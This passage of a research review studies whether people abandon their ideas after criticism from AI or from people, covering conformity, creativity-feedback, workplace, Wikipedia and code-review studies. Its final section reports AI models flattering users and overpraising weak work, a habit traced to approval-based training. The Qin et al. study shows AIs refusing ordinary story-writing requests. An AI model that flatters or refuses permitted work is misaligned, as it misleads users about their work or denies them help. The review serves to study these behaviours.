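|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 49% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 73% | 42% | 75% |
| Speed dating | 56% | 32% | 65% |

When all three AIs were wrong, people usually gave up a correct answer. When one AI dissented, most people kept theirs. The tasks had only two possible answers, so the dissenting AI always took the participant's side. Dissent might be less comforting when AIs criticize a story, because an assistant can reject the criticism that the premise is derivative and still dislike the ending.

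Tsuchiya and Baba didn't control when the AIs agreed, which complicates the comparison. A case that three AIs all get wrong is probably confusing, so people may have been less sure of their correct answers to begin with. Each column for three AIs also comes from only about 30 people per task.

Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, too. When all three AIs were right and the participant was wrong, people corrected their answer 90% of the time on the income task, compared with 46% when one AI dissented. Overall, people who initially disagreed with the AIs ended up at least as accurate when the panel was unanimous as when it was split. But for authors, agreement between commercial assistants may be weaker evidence than it seems, because Kim and colleagues found that different models tend to make the same mistakes.

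Most participants felt little pressure from the AIs. Their average rating of it was below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6 in every condition. A few said they felt they had to go along with the majority, but informational influence seems to have been the more common reason for yielding.

In Lee and Lee (2026), *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, 127 people discussed a factual claim and a question of values with three AI agents in a group chat. Opinions on the factual claim changed fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed the participant throughout. Opinions on the question of values changed less, and the changes were less consistent.

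Some participants became more convinced of their original view instead. This often happened after they checked the agents' claims, or when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted and seemed coordinated. Some participants dismissed supportive agents as "yes-men" and paid more attention to the one that disagreed. This fits the earlier worked example, in which criticism from an assistant known for flattery carried extra weight.

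Neither of these experiments included a group of human advisers, so they can't show whether three AIs have more authority than three classmates. Kitadai and Nakamoto (2026), in *The Conformity Effects of AI-Generated Advice on Individual Choice*, registered a plan for an experiment that would compare advice from one or several AIs with advice from one or several people on a counting task. They calculate that 60 people per group would let them reliably detect only differences of about 23 percentage points or more.

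### One expert against a crowd of users

Authors often hear from both an AI and other people. Penn State's *AI advice as influential as humans', but positive crowd opinion still overpowers* describes an older experiment that tested the two against each other. The 353 participants saw a screenshot of a website that rated photos for business profiles. The screenshot showed a verdict from an AI or human expert, along with the opinion of ordinary users.

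The AI expert was as influential as the human one. But both lost influence when they criticized a photo that ordinary users liked. Praise from peers can therefore weaken the effect of expert criticism, so the student might keep her lighthouse story if she reads five enthusiastic comments from classmates alongside the AI's criticism.

This is one of the few experiments to include both an AI and people resembling peers, but it doesn't show whose criticism does more damage. The negative verdict came from the expert and the encouragement from the crowd, so the effect of who was speaking can't be separated from the effect of what they said. People may also just prefer good news. Judging a profile photo on a screenshot is also very different from deciding whether to finish a story.

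### Tasks, reasons and ownership

Atamer, Pinto and colleagues (2026) studied 482 adults and found that disagreement from an AI did not significantly lower their confidence in their own choices. This counts against the idea that people treat an AI's verdict as final. The result is stronger evidence against a large loss of confidence than against a small one, because even a comparison between two groups of 241 people would often miss a difference of less than a quarter of a standard deviation.

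People can also yield to an AI and still feel confident. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, people were usually slightly more confident in their final answers than in their first ones, even though many had switched. Someone who adopts an AI's answer may feel surer because the AI agrees with her. A writer could likewise drop a story after an AI criticizes it and feel quite confident in her decision.

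The type of task explains some of the disagreement between studies, but perhaps less than it seems. In Riva and colleagues' picture experiment, people slightly favoured the human, but the AI gave a one-word answer with no argument. In the moral dilemmas, an AI that gave only an answer also had little influence, and adding a short justification greatly increased it. The apparent human advantage on subjective questions may therefore shrink when an AI explains its answer, as assistants now do by default. Nobody has shown this for stories or designs, where people may care less about arguments than about whether a reader enjoyed the work.

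People should be harder to sway when an idea is their own. Deutsch and Gerard found that people yielded much less after writing down their own answer, and someone who has developed an idea has usually done far more than that. Participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment often gave up an answer they had already recorded, but they had spent perhaps a minute on it, and the AI gave them a ready-made replacement. Someone who gives up a premise of their own idea has to find another one, which is a reason to keep it.

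The most useful test would ask people to decide whether to keep or replace a story outline after it is criticised, with half judging their own outline and half a stranger's. If labelling the criticism as AI-generated affected only decisions about strangers' outlines, the experiments on dots, images and pupils' marks would be weak evidence about whether people abandon their own ideas. If the label affected both equally, those experiments would be much more worrying.

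### Beginners and experts

These experiments offer little evidence that beginners defer to an AI more than experts do. Some of Liel and Zalmanson's workers followed bad advice even though they could do the task perfectly. The Greek teachers had about 20 years of experience on average, and the effect of the AI label on harsh marks did not vary significantly with how long they had taught.

The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or considered themselves good with technology. The AI label increased the error by 0.53 points for humanities teachers but had almost no effect for science and mathematics teachers. These comparisons are tentative because the estimates for some of the groups overlap, but they suggest that knowing a subject protects teachers less against the label's influence when the standards are open to interpretation,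 as they are for fiction.

The finding about technology resembles Li and colleagues' claim that AI criticism hurts most when people think they understand AI. However, *The Type of Task Matters* found that earlier use of generative AI did not consistently predict whom people followed. Both results could be right, because using a chatbot often is different from feeling confident about technology.

None of these studies gave beginners and professionals the same task and compared how much each group yielded. A beginner may know too little to reject a bad verdict and would need someone to explain what good work looks like. A professional may recognise that the verdict is wrong but not bother to overrule it, and would need a reason to take a second look.

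## Experiments on AI judgement of creative ideas

Creativity researchers ask people to come up with ideas, such as unusual uses for a brick or a new ending for a story, and some use software to judge the results. Participants therefore have ideas of their own to abandon, although these are usually only a few minutes old. In the experiments on authority, by contrast, participants mostly judged pictures, predictions or other people's work.

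### Ideas that people keep to themselves

Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming in the mid-20th century, told groups to postpone criticism until they had finished producing ideas, so that nobody would stick to safe suggestions. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, propose a framework for using AI in innovation but report no new data. They say employees often hold back novel ideas because they expect others to judge them, and cite experiments by Diehl and Stroebe (1987). Those experiments suggested that fear of judgement reduces the number of ideas people offer, but Diehl and Stroebe attributed most of the ideas lost in brainstorming groups to people having to wait while others talk.

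People may abandon an idea without mentioning it to anyone, and so without hearing any criticism. De Freitas and colleagues think AI can help because people will tell a model ideas that they wouldn't raise in a meeting. However, the fear of being judged returns when they have to present those ideas to coworkers.

AI and human critics are harder to compare outside the laboratory if people show an AI ideas they would keep from other people. Suppose a student has ten story ideas but dares to show her classmates only four, and forgets the rest. The classmates talk her out of one, so she keeps three. If she instead shows all ten to an AI and it talks her out of five, she keeps five, even though she abandons half of the ideas she shares rather than a quarter. A survey that counted only shared ideas would make the AI look twice as discouraging as the classmates.

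### Scores that arrive with each idea

Software can break Osborn's rule by judging each idea as soon as someone has it. The largest test of this is *Artificial intelligence enhances human creativity through real-time evaluative feedback* (de Chantal, Beaty and colleagues, 2025), which reports a preregistered online experiment with 554 people of varying expertise and a year-long experiment in a museum exhibit with 36,198 people. Participants thought up solutions to real-world problems or made sketches, and trained AI models gave them feedback as they worked, evaluating their ideas without supplying any.

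The feedback made people's work more original in both words and pictures. Part of the gain came from changes in how people judged their own originality. Someone who thinks "doorstop" is a clever use for a brick has little reason to look further, but a low score may lead her to set a higher standard for her next idea. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gain, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign people's opinions of their own work.

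The museum experiment was also so large that even a small effect could be statistically significant. If half the visitors received feedback, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations would usually have reached significance.

A higher average doesn't show whether people who got a low score improved the idea, replaced it or gave up, because any of these could raise the average. If the visitors with the least original sketches left, for example, the remaining sketches would be more original on average even if nobody had improved theirs. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to follow individual ideas and count the people who left without finishing.

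Replacing an idea means abandoning it, but in such tasks that is often the right thing to do. A use for a brick takes seconds to think of, and there are plenty of others. The student with the lighthouse story would lose more by giving up her premise after a low score, especially if she had already written several scenes.

De Chantal's laboratory, CREO, had previously tested a program that scored originality by analysing the meaning of people's words. In three studies with 120, 250 and 264 people, participants thought of unusual uses for objects. Those who received the program's feedback did better than those who received no feedback, random feedback or repeated instructions to be creative. The comparison with random feedback suggests that people benefited from the information in the scores and not just from being scored.

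People found the real feedback motivating, and their emotions didn't differ from those of people who received no feedback. Random feedback left them with less positive emotion. Automatic judgement doesn't in itself seem to discourage people, at least when the scores make sense and some are good.

In a later study of 230 people, de Chantal, Houde-Labrecque and colleagues found that the gain in originality lasted into a further task without feedback. But people who had received feedback were no better than the others at judging which of their own ideas were original, as both groups were already fairly accurate.

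This doesn't quite fit the explanation based on self-judgement. The two results are compatible if feedback makes people stricter with themselves but no more accurate. They might then reject more of their good ideas along with the bad ones, which would matter little when listing uses for a brick but could matter a lot when writing a novel.

### When the scores are harsh

Two older experiments tested harsh scores directly. For *Emotion and Creativity*, de Rooij, Corr and Jones (2015) built a program that scored each idea from 0 to 100 by how rare it was compared with thousands of earlier ones. They could secretly shift the scores to make ideas look less or more original than people would normally expect. Forty-nine people then thought of uses for a brick, a paperclip and a knife, spending four minutes on each object. Their scores were harsh for one object, neutral for another and kind for the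 third.

The table shows the share of ideas that counted as original under the program's unshifted scores, and how people rated their satisfaction and frustration from 1 to 9.

| Scores people saw | Original ideas | Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 22.5% | 3.42 | 5.87 |
| Neutral | 25.4% | 4.80 | 5.13 |
| Kind | 29.2% | 6.14 | 3.80 |

Harsh scores had a large effect on people's mood and a smaller one on their ideas. The only statistically significant difference in originality was between people given harsh scores and people given kind ones, so it's unclear whether harsh scores lowered originality, kind scores raised it, or both. People couldn't leave before the four minutes were up, and de Rooij and colleagues did not report whether low scores led people to drop particular lines of thought.

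Five participants admitted entering bizarre ideas to get high scores, and the researchers excluded the affected results. Their behaviour suggests that people might also abandon an idea without feeling discouraged. A writer who wants an AI's approval, for example, might replace a premise she likes with one she thinks the AI will reward.

In *Creativity and Emotion*, de Rooij, Corr and Jones (2017) varied the order of harsh and kind scores across two tasks. They analysed the second task for 53 people, in four groups of about 13. People whose scores went from harsh to kind did best, with 39% of their ideas counting as original, and those whose scores went from kind to harsh did worst, with 17%. The figure was 24% for people who got harsh scores both times, but groups this small can't show whether praise beforehand makes criticism more damaging. That question matters for assistants that usually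 flatter their users, because any criticism they give will usually follow praise.

People whose scores turned harsh were frustrated, but they felt no further short of their expectations than people who got kind scores both times. The researchers suggest that the frustrated participants may have blamed the program. If so, people could protect their confidence by deciding that the AI is wrong. However, participants in the 2015 experiment thought harsh scores were about as reliable as kind ones, which counts against this suggestion.

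### Who responds to the AI label

Everyone in those experiments knew that software was judging them, so the experiments can't show whether labelling the source matters. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) did vary the labels, but on example ideas rather than criticism. More than 800 people from over 40 countries each suggested creative uses for five everyday objects, such as a tyre or a shoe. Before each suggestion, they saw examples from earlier participants, ChatGPT or both. Labels identified the AI's ideas in some rounds but not others.

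Labelling the AI's ideas made no difference overall. It did affect how closely people followed those ideas if they considered themselves less creative, but not if they considered themselves highly creative. When the ideas were labelled, people borrowed more from them for difficult objects than for easy ones. Ashkinaze and colleagues call this finding speculative because it rests on few objects.

If criticism works the same way, the AI label should matter most to people who doubt their own creativity. That would fit Deutsch and Gerard's expectation that people yield more when they distrust their own judgement. But borrowing an idea is very different from dropping one, and none of these participants had their ideas criticised. Many came from a newsletter for creative professionals or from online forums about writing and AI, so even those who gave themselves low ratings may not have been typical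 beginners.

### Creative confidence

Working with an AI might affect people's confidence even if the AI never criticises them. *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Min Tang and colleagues with 202 university students in Germany. Some worked in pairs and others with ChatGPT or Google. They thought of unusual uses for trousers and a fork, imagined a world without food, and tried to solve a related problem.

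Only the students who worked in human pairs became more confident in their creativity. They saw their partners as equal contributors, whereas those who used ChatGPT thought it had done most of the creative work. Students who used Google felt that the ideas were mainly their own, but their confidence didn't rise, so ownership alone doesn't explain the difference. Working with another person may have been more enjoyable, or may have reassured students that someone else found the task hard too.

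This result is about collaborators rather than critics, but it suggests that a student who replaces her writing group with an AI could miss encouragement that would help her through later criticism.

The same experiment gives a reason to doubt an AI's verdicts. Human judges thought the pairs' ideas were more original than those produced with ChatGPT, but an automated scoring system scored the ChatGPT ideas higher. The system gave longer ideas higher scores, and ChatGPT's advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length. A two-paragraph outline might therefore get a lower score than a longer one with the same premise.

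Addis (2026) found that ChatGPT rated human creative work about as consistently as expert judges did. This doesn't show that the ratings were accurate, because a judge who always preferred longer answers would also be consistent.

Wang, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Understanding How AI-Assisted Evaluation Influences Innovative Processes, Collaboration, and Creative Confidence*, came closer to measuring abandonment by recording which ideas people preferred before and after an AI judged them. Thirty design students worked in six teams on services for space missions. Each team ranked three or four of its own concepts, then showed them to an AI that scored them on five criteria, explained the scores and suggested improvements. The teams then made their final rankings.

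The AI's judgement rarely changed the teams' choices. Students said they valued it as a second opinion but checked its comments against their own aims. This is some of the best evidence that people can hear an AI's criticism of their ideas without simply obeying it.

The teams may have had little reason to change their minds, though. Their original rankings already correlated moderately with the AI's (0.58 across all 22 concepts), and they had studied its scoring criteria beforehand. They also had to record whether they accepted or rejected the AI's points and why. A student alone with an assistant has no teammates to defend her idea and doesn't have to justify accepting the AI's criticism.

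Although the students kept most of their preferences, their average creative confidence fell from 4.17 to 3.58. Their rating of how well the team worked together fell by a similar amount, while their trust in the AI hardly changed. Students also said that the AI had made them more confident in their choices, so they may have felt surer of which concept was best while feeling less creative themselves. If their creative confidence stayed low, they could be quicker to abandon a later idea. The drop is still much less severe than creative mortification, in which a person no longer wants to pursue the activity.

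The study had no comparison group, so the AI may not have caused the fall. Students might have felt less creative because they had spent the second part of a tiring session comparing concepts instead of inventing them. Giving some teams the same scores and comments from another team would have shown whether the critic mattered.

### AI that disagrees or refuses

Some researchers dispute Osborn's advice to postpone criticism, because they think disagreement makes people more creative by stopping a group from settling on the obvious answer. De Freitas and colleagues describe a compromise in which groups that build on each other's ideas explore more widely, while groups that criticise refine a smaller number. They recommend keeping these as separate stages and having an AI make the strongest case for each idea before anyone scores it. Their paper does not test these proposals.

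Bouter and Saunders (2025), in *When AI Says No*, tested a disagreeable AI on a task much like the student's. They gave 22 people a short story with its ending removed and asked each to write three endings. An AI then commented on every ending. The researchers told it to play devil's advocate with some participants and to be agreeable with others. Everyone then wrote three more endings and could revise the earlier ones or start afresh.

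Three experts ranked the 66 final endings by creativity. On average, each expert preferred the endings from people who had faced the disagreeable AI, but the combined difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The test was one-sided, in favor of the disagreeable AI. Testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double the p-value to 0.22, which makes the evidence weaker. With so few people, the experiment was likely to detect only a very large effect, around one standard deviation or more.

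People who faced the disagreeable AI reported somewhat more anxiety, though this could also be due to chance. All of them kept writing, because the task required three more endings. Most were students or professionals with a creative background, and several said the exchange was too short to engage with the AI properly. A beginner who had spent a month on a story might react differently.

In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied an AI that refuses to help at all. They showed 22 creative writers examples of the AI refusing ordinary requests, such as writing the start of a story. In some refusals, the AI explained that an AI lacks the necessary abilities. In others, it said that asking was inappropriate, or suggested activities such as visiting a café for inspiration. The tone ranged from humorous to critical.

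Writers' reactions to the AI's refusals depended on factors such as their stage of writing, their beliefs about good writing and the role they wanted the AI to play. In an earlier round of interviews, one writer said, "If I'm refused, I need a reasonable reason so that it's more acceptable." These findings come from interviews, and the idea that refusals could help writers in everyday use remains a proposal. Qin and colleagues relied partly on what writers imagined they would do, because a refusal can end the process that researchers want to observe.

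Refusing to help with an idea also differs from criticizing it. If an AI won't write the opening of the lighthouse story, the student's opinion of her premise doesn't change, and the refusal might prompt her to write it herself. But if she asked for help because she was stuck, she might stop there. Researchers would then need to find out whether she had lost faith in the idea or only lacked the help to continue.

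### The missing comparison

We know of no experiment in which people received identical criticism of their own idea, labelled as coming from either an AI or a peer, and researchers recorded whether they kept the idea. One may well exist, since work on this question is scattered across psychology, education, management and design. In one of the closest experiments, Li and colleagues varied the label in their coffee-area task, but they criticised people's overall performance and used a manager as the human critic. In another, Wang, Li and Zhu tracked people's own concepts but had no human critic for comparison.

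Bouter and Saunders may already have some of the missing data. Their participants wrote endings before and after the AI's comments, so comparing the two sets would show how many criticised endings they kept in some form. This would give a first estimate of how often people drop a story idea when an AI argues against it, compared with when an AI encourages them. It couldn't show whether a classmate's criticism would have had a different effect.

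## Records and interviews from real use

Criticism can affect people's pay at work, and in online communities it can get something they published removed. Records of how people respond to it are therefore more realistic than answers about an imaginary job. They are also harder to interpret, because people usually choose whether to ask an AI system for feedback. Someone who already doubts an idea may be especially likely to ask, and would have been more likely to drop the idea even without the criticism.

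### An AI that corrected debt collectors

*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) avoided that problem by analysing a randomised experiment at a large financial services company. For a month, 265 employees who phoned customers about overdue payments got a daily email that pointed out mistakes in their calls from the day before and suggested better wording. An AI found the mistakes for about half of the employees, and managers found them for the rest. The company separately randomised the source named in the email, so some employees were told that the AI's feedback came from a manager, and others were told that a manager's feedback came from the AI.

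The table shows the average amount that each employee collected per day, in local currency.

| Actual source of the feedback | Labelled as AI | Labelled as a manager |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| Manager | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Feedback from the AI led employees to collect 12.9% more than feedback from managers did. The AI identified more than twice as many mistakes per email as managers did and suggested more ways to fix each one. But labeling feedback as the AI's reduced collections by 5.4% compared with labeling it as a manager's. Employees who knowingly got AI feedback still collected about 7% more than those who knowingly got a manager's.

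The label had a larger effect on whether employees corrected their mistakes than on uptake in the classroom experiments, where it made little difference. Among employees who got the AI's feedback, those who knew its source had eliminated an average of 14.1 mistakes by the fourth week, 23% fewer than the 18.4 among those who thought it came from a manager. Fear for their jobs may explain some of the difference between the two settings. Employees who saw the AI label trusted the feedback less and worried more that AI would replace them. A student asking about her story has less reason to worry about that.

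None of these employees had received feedback from an AI before, and the experiment took place before ChatGPT existed. People who use AI every day might react differently.

The AI label did less harm to employees who had been at the company longer. Tong and colleagues therefore suggest giving AI feedback to experienced employees and a manager's feedback to novices. But the employees had averaged three months at the company, and none had been there longer than seven, so the experiment is weak evidence about long-serving employees.

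No employee left the company during the month, but with about 130 people in the groups that saw the AI label, the true departure rate could still be as high as about 2% a month. These employees were also learning to follow the company's recommended scripts rather than developing their own ideas.

### Learning from a failed test

Cambridge Judge Business School's *How AI can make us more receptive to negative feedback* (2024) describes a study of Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests. Tengjian Zou, Gokhan Ertug and Thomas Roulet analysed 988 contests from 2010 to 2018, with more than 93,000 participants. A machine tests each solution and reports whether it fails, but doesn't explain how to fix it. Contestants also get negative feedback from their peers, who can earn points by finding errors in their solutions.

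Contestants learned from the machine's failure reports. Those who had received more of these reports also learned more from failures that other contestants pointed out, though how much more depended on how closely related the tasks were. The researchers think the machine's reports make people realise they have something to learn, so they pay more attention to their peers.

If the same is true of stories, an AI's criticism could make the student more interested in what her classmates think. Chao and Choi worried that people would accept an AI's verdict and never seek another opinion.

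However, the Codeforces machine is designed to catch nearly every possible error, so contestants have good reason to trust it, while no such test exists for a story premise. Contestants who gave up after repeated failures also have no later results to analyse, and those who remained may have been unusually good at coping with failure.

### Newcomers who leave Wikipedia

Wikipedia records its volunteers' edits, so researchers can see who stops contributing. Anyone can undo, or revert, someone else's edit. The number of active editors peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) investigated whether rejection was driving newcomers away.

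Researchers sampled Wikipedia newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011 and, with help from volunteers from the site, judged the quality of their first edits. This left 1,708 newcomers who seemed to be trying to help, even if their edits weren't good. The researchers counted newcomers as staying if they made another edit between two and six months after their first session.

Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of these well-meaning newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share who stayed fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. But the extra reverts can't directly explain most of that fall. They affected about 12% of newcomers. If about a quarter of those would otherwise have stayed, losing all of them would have lowered the share who stayed by about three percentage points, and it fell by 14.

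Halfaker and colleagues also found that well-meaning newcomers were less likely to stay if someone had used a software tool to revert their edits. For a newcomer with a 20% chance of staying, the estimates imply that an ordinary revert lowers the chance to about 13%, and one made with a tool lowers it to less than 2%. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from nearly zero to nearly 13%. Tools may also have caught the worst edits, made by people who might have been more likely to leave anyway.

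People made most of the decisions, so these results don't compare a machine's judgement with a person's. Wikipedia has bots that revert vandalism automatically, but most tool-based rejections of newcomers came from people using programs that help them judge edits quickly. One of these programs, Huggle, shows suspicious edits in a queue and lets its user reject each one with one click.

The harm may have come from the lack of contact with another person. When newcomers asked about a revert on an article's discussion page, editors who had reverted manually replied 56% of the time in 2010. Huggle users replied only 7% of the time on average, but users of Twinkle, another tool, replied 53% of the time, so using software doesn't by itself explain the low rate. An AI assistant answers follow-up questions, which might make its criticism less discouraging than a revert from someone who never replies.

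In the company suggestion scheme and on Reddit, people contributed more after rejection, which seems to contradict the Wikipedia results. But the Reddit study compared a negative response with silence, and on Wikipedia silence means that a newcomer's edit has succeeded and stays in the encyclopedia.

Shaw and Hill, with a colleague, repeated some of these analyses on hundreds of other wikis and reproduced some of the original findings. Such records are valuable because they show people leaving rather than saying that they might. But people who leave Wikipedia are withdrawing from a community, and they could still publish the same material elsewhere.

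### Code that never gets merged

Programmers propose changes to shared projects on GitHub, a site for hosting software, by submitting pull requests. A project's maintainers can merge a pull request into its code, close it unmerged, or leave it open. Researchers often call the pull requests closed unmerged abandoned, but the maintainers may have rejected a change that its author still wanted to pursue. Counting all of them as abandoned therefore overstates how often authors give up their own ideas.

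Early review bots ran fixed checks, such as measuring how much of the new code a project's tests covered. After projects adopted them, the number of merged pull requests rose and the number of unmerged ones fell. These changes give no sign that automated criticism made contributors give up more often.

Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied a more capable critic, Copilot Reviewer, an AI that comments on code in ordinary language. GitHub introduced it in February 2025. They compared 689 maintainers who began using it with 1,902 who did not.

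In the first month after the adoption of AI review, people submitted many more pull requests. The number soon fell back to its earlier level and eventually dropped below the comparison group's. People's pull requests also added about 14% fewer lines of code, while automated accounts submitted a growing number of pull requests. Xu and colleagues suggest that AI review may discourage people from contributing directly.

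Maintainers chose when to adopt the AI, however, and they may have automated other work at the same time. Contributors who hand a routine update to a bot haven't abandoned an idea. People may also have made their pull requests smaller because the AI seemed to speed up small changes more than large ones. The study can't show how many contributors gave up after criticism, because its analysis of merging treats dropped pull requests the same as those still waiting for a decision.

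Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, counted pull requests that were closed without being merged. This happened to 35% of the 281 pull requests on which only AI reviewers had commented, compared with 22% of the 1,176 on which only people had commented.

We might expect a difference like this if AI criticism made people give up, but AI agents wrote the code in these pull requests, and the people who started those agents may have had little attachment to the results. Maintainers may also have commented mainly on pull requests they thought were worth merging, in which case the lack of human comments would indicate a weak proposal rather than cause it to fail.

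Including code written by people would also make it harder to compare AI reviewers with human ones, because any difference between them could come from who wrote the code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-written pull requests received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. Pull requests written by people were more likely to get reviews only from people.

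Chowdhury and Ferdous attribute the higher closure rate partly to unhelpful comments. They examined 98 closed pull requests that only AIs had reviewed, and in 60% of them, at most 30% of the comments raised an important problem. But they didn't examine the comments on merged pull requests, and those comments might have been equally unhelpful. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) covers 4,532 pull requests from the same dataset and reports no meaningful link between the quality of bots' feedback and what happened to the pull requests.

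Programmers can also ignore an AI reviewer. According to *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), 60% of valid comments from people led to code changes, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid comments from AI, depending on the tool. At the company in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers carried out 73.8% of an AI's suggestions. Employees may feel less free than volunteers to ignore a tool their employer has installed. The company's AI may also have given better advice.

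After that company introduced the AI, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours and 52 minutes to 8 hours and 20 minutes. AI criticism can evidently create extra work without making people give up, at least when their job requires them to finish.

### Reviewers who resisted

Records rarely show why someone ignored criticism or stopped working. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* reports some explanations from reviewers for ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. After they submitted their reviews of research papers, an AI privately suggested improvements. It looked for vague comments, possible misunderstandings and an unprofessional tone. The researchers surveyed 51 reviewers and interviewed nine of them.

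Several reviewers ignored the AI because they found its comments too general, and some resented it. One, who had already finished his review and didn't want to return to it, said, "I don't like this AI. It's like a critic." Those who made changes mostly added explanations or clarified their wording. One reported "some language changes, but not my decisions", so even people who follow an AI's advice can keep their original judgement.

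The reviewers had reasons to keep their opinions that may not apply to a beginner. The conference had chosen them for their expertise, and the AI mostly commented on how they expressed their opinions rather than whether they were right. The timing of the feedback probably mattered too, since the student with the lighthouse story has only a two-paragraph outline to defend.

The people who answered the survey may also have been unusually willing to revise. More than half of them changed their reviews. In the conference's own trial, which covered more than 20,000 reviews, reviewers revised about a quarter. The researchers suggest that people who joined their study were already more engaged in reviewing.

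People who give up are probably even harder to reach. Suppose 30 of every 100 beginners abandon an idea after an AI criticises it. If 40% of those who continue answer a later survey, but only 5% of those who stop do, researchers will hear from 28 who continued and one or two who stopped. They would conclude that about 5% of beginners gave up, when the true figure is 30%.

### Artists who felt encouraged

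The digital artists in Rajabli and colleagues' study were much more positive about AI criticism. One felt able to learn "rather than feel belittled for trying to learn how to improve". Another was "really excited to get back into drawing now", which is almost the opposite of creative mortification.

The tool, Artly, was designed to be encouraging. It first showed artists a summary of what worked well in their picture, then let them open more detailed comments with suggested improvements and step-by-step instructions. Their reactions show that people can welcome an AI's criticism of their unfinished work when it tells them how to continue, but not how the same artists would have responded if Artly had called the whole picture unoriginal.

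One professional complained that there was "no way of telling if the AI understands what your vision really is". Artists with a less definite vision may find an AI's suggestions easier to accept. This could help them improve, but it could also draw them away from an unusual idea before they have worked it out.

Some participants may also have wanted to be kind about Artly because it was Rajabli's tool and he had recruited them through his own online network. He is a professional artist with more than 250,000 followers. The sessions lasted about half an hour, and the researchers didn't follow up to see who finished their pictures.

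Four of the 38 participants accepted an invitation to send in their work from before and after using Artly. All four had kept working on their illustrations, but anyone who had abandoned theirs would have had no second version to send.

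## How assistants now judge people's ideas, and what their developers ask of them

If an assistant rarely criticises ideas, its criticism can't lead many people to abandon theirs. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the leading assistants often praise weak work, although the rate varies widely by model and subject.

### How often assistants praise weak work

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured how often language models praise people more than their work deserves. They showed each model something supposedly written by a user with a given background, such as a child or an engineer. They estimated how much praise the work warranted, based on how good it was relative to what one would expect from that user, and counted anything above that as excessive. "Great job" for a simple sum could therefore suit a five-year-old but not an engineer.

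The table shows the share of replies with excessive praise.

| Model | All tasks | Moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 53.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 67.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised only 1.3% of the time in economics and 0.3% in chemistry, where answers are right or wrong. But it praised the "poetic, contemplative quality" of a meaningless sentence about the universe being "the ground of a jumble of balance". Like that sentence, a story premise has no right answer, so the rate for premises is probably closer to the right-hand column. However, Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't test stories or business plans, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

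People also disagree about how much praise is too much. Two teachers with decades of experience agreed with each other only moderately (0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and less with the researchers (0.45). The measure of excessive praise also counts replies with too little praise as faultless, so a model that never praised anyone would get a perfect score.

*Help Me Write a Story* (2025) tests models on short stories with planted flaws. It uses a more balanced standard, under which a model should be able to recognise when a story is already good but shouldn't give only positive comments while problems remain.

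Cheng (2026) reported in *Science* that when people ask for personal advice, AI models endorse their actions 49% more often than humans do. Approving of how someone handled a quarrel is different from approving of a story's plot, but the study is a useful comparison because it includes a human baseline.

None of these rates measures how many people the praise misleads. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) that sycophancy researchers don't evaluate how people perceive the replies. The student with the lighthouse story, for example, might dismiss "What a wonderful premise!" as politeness and remember only the criticism that follows.

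### Why training on approval produces flattery

Companies train assistants partly on human approval. People compare two replies and choose the one they prefer, a second program learns to predict their choices, and the company adjusts the assistant to write replies that the program scores highly. If people tend to choose replies that agree with them, the assistant learns to agree. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people do tend to choose such replies, and that they sometimes chose a well-written flattering reply over a correct one.

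People's tendency to choose the more agreeable reply seems to be fairly weak. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human choices. In one, HH-RLHF, the chosen reply was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The table gives this gap for all claims and for two kinds of claim that users made about their own actions and work.

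| Collection | All claims | Valid claims about own work | Unverifiable claims about own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.6 | 15.1 | 8.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 8.6 | 11.5 | 7.9 |
| Community Alignment | 1.5 | 3.1 | -1.5 |

People favoured agreement most when the user was right, which is reasonable. But a model trained on these choices could still learn to agree with users whether or not they are right.

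Companies also use AI models to grade replies, and the grading instructions can add to inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with graders that rewarded qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the graders gave those qualities less weight.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update because the model had become, in OpenAI's words, "overly flattering or agreeable", as Peters reported in *OpenAI says its GPT-4o update could be ‘uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress’*. OpenAI had started rewarding the model for users' thumbs-up ratings, which weakened an older reward that had limited flattery.

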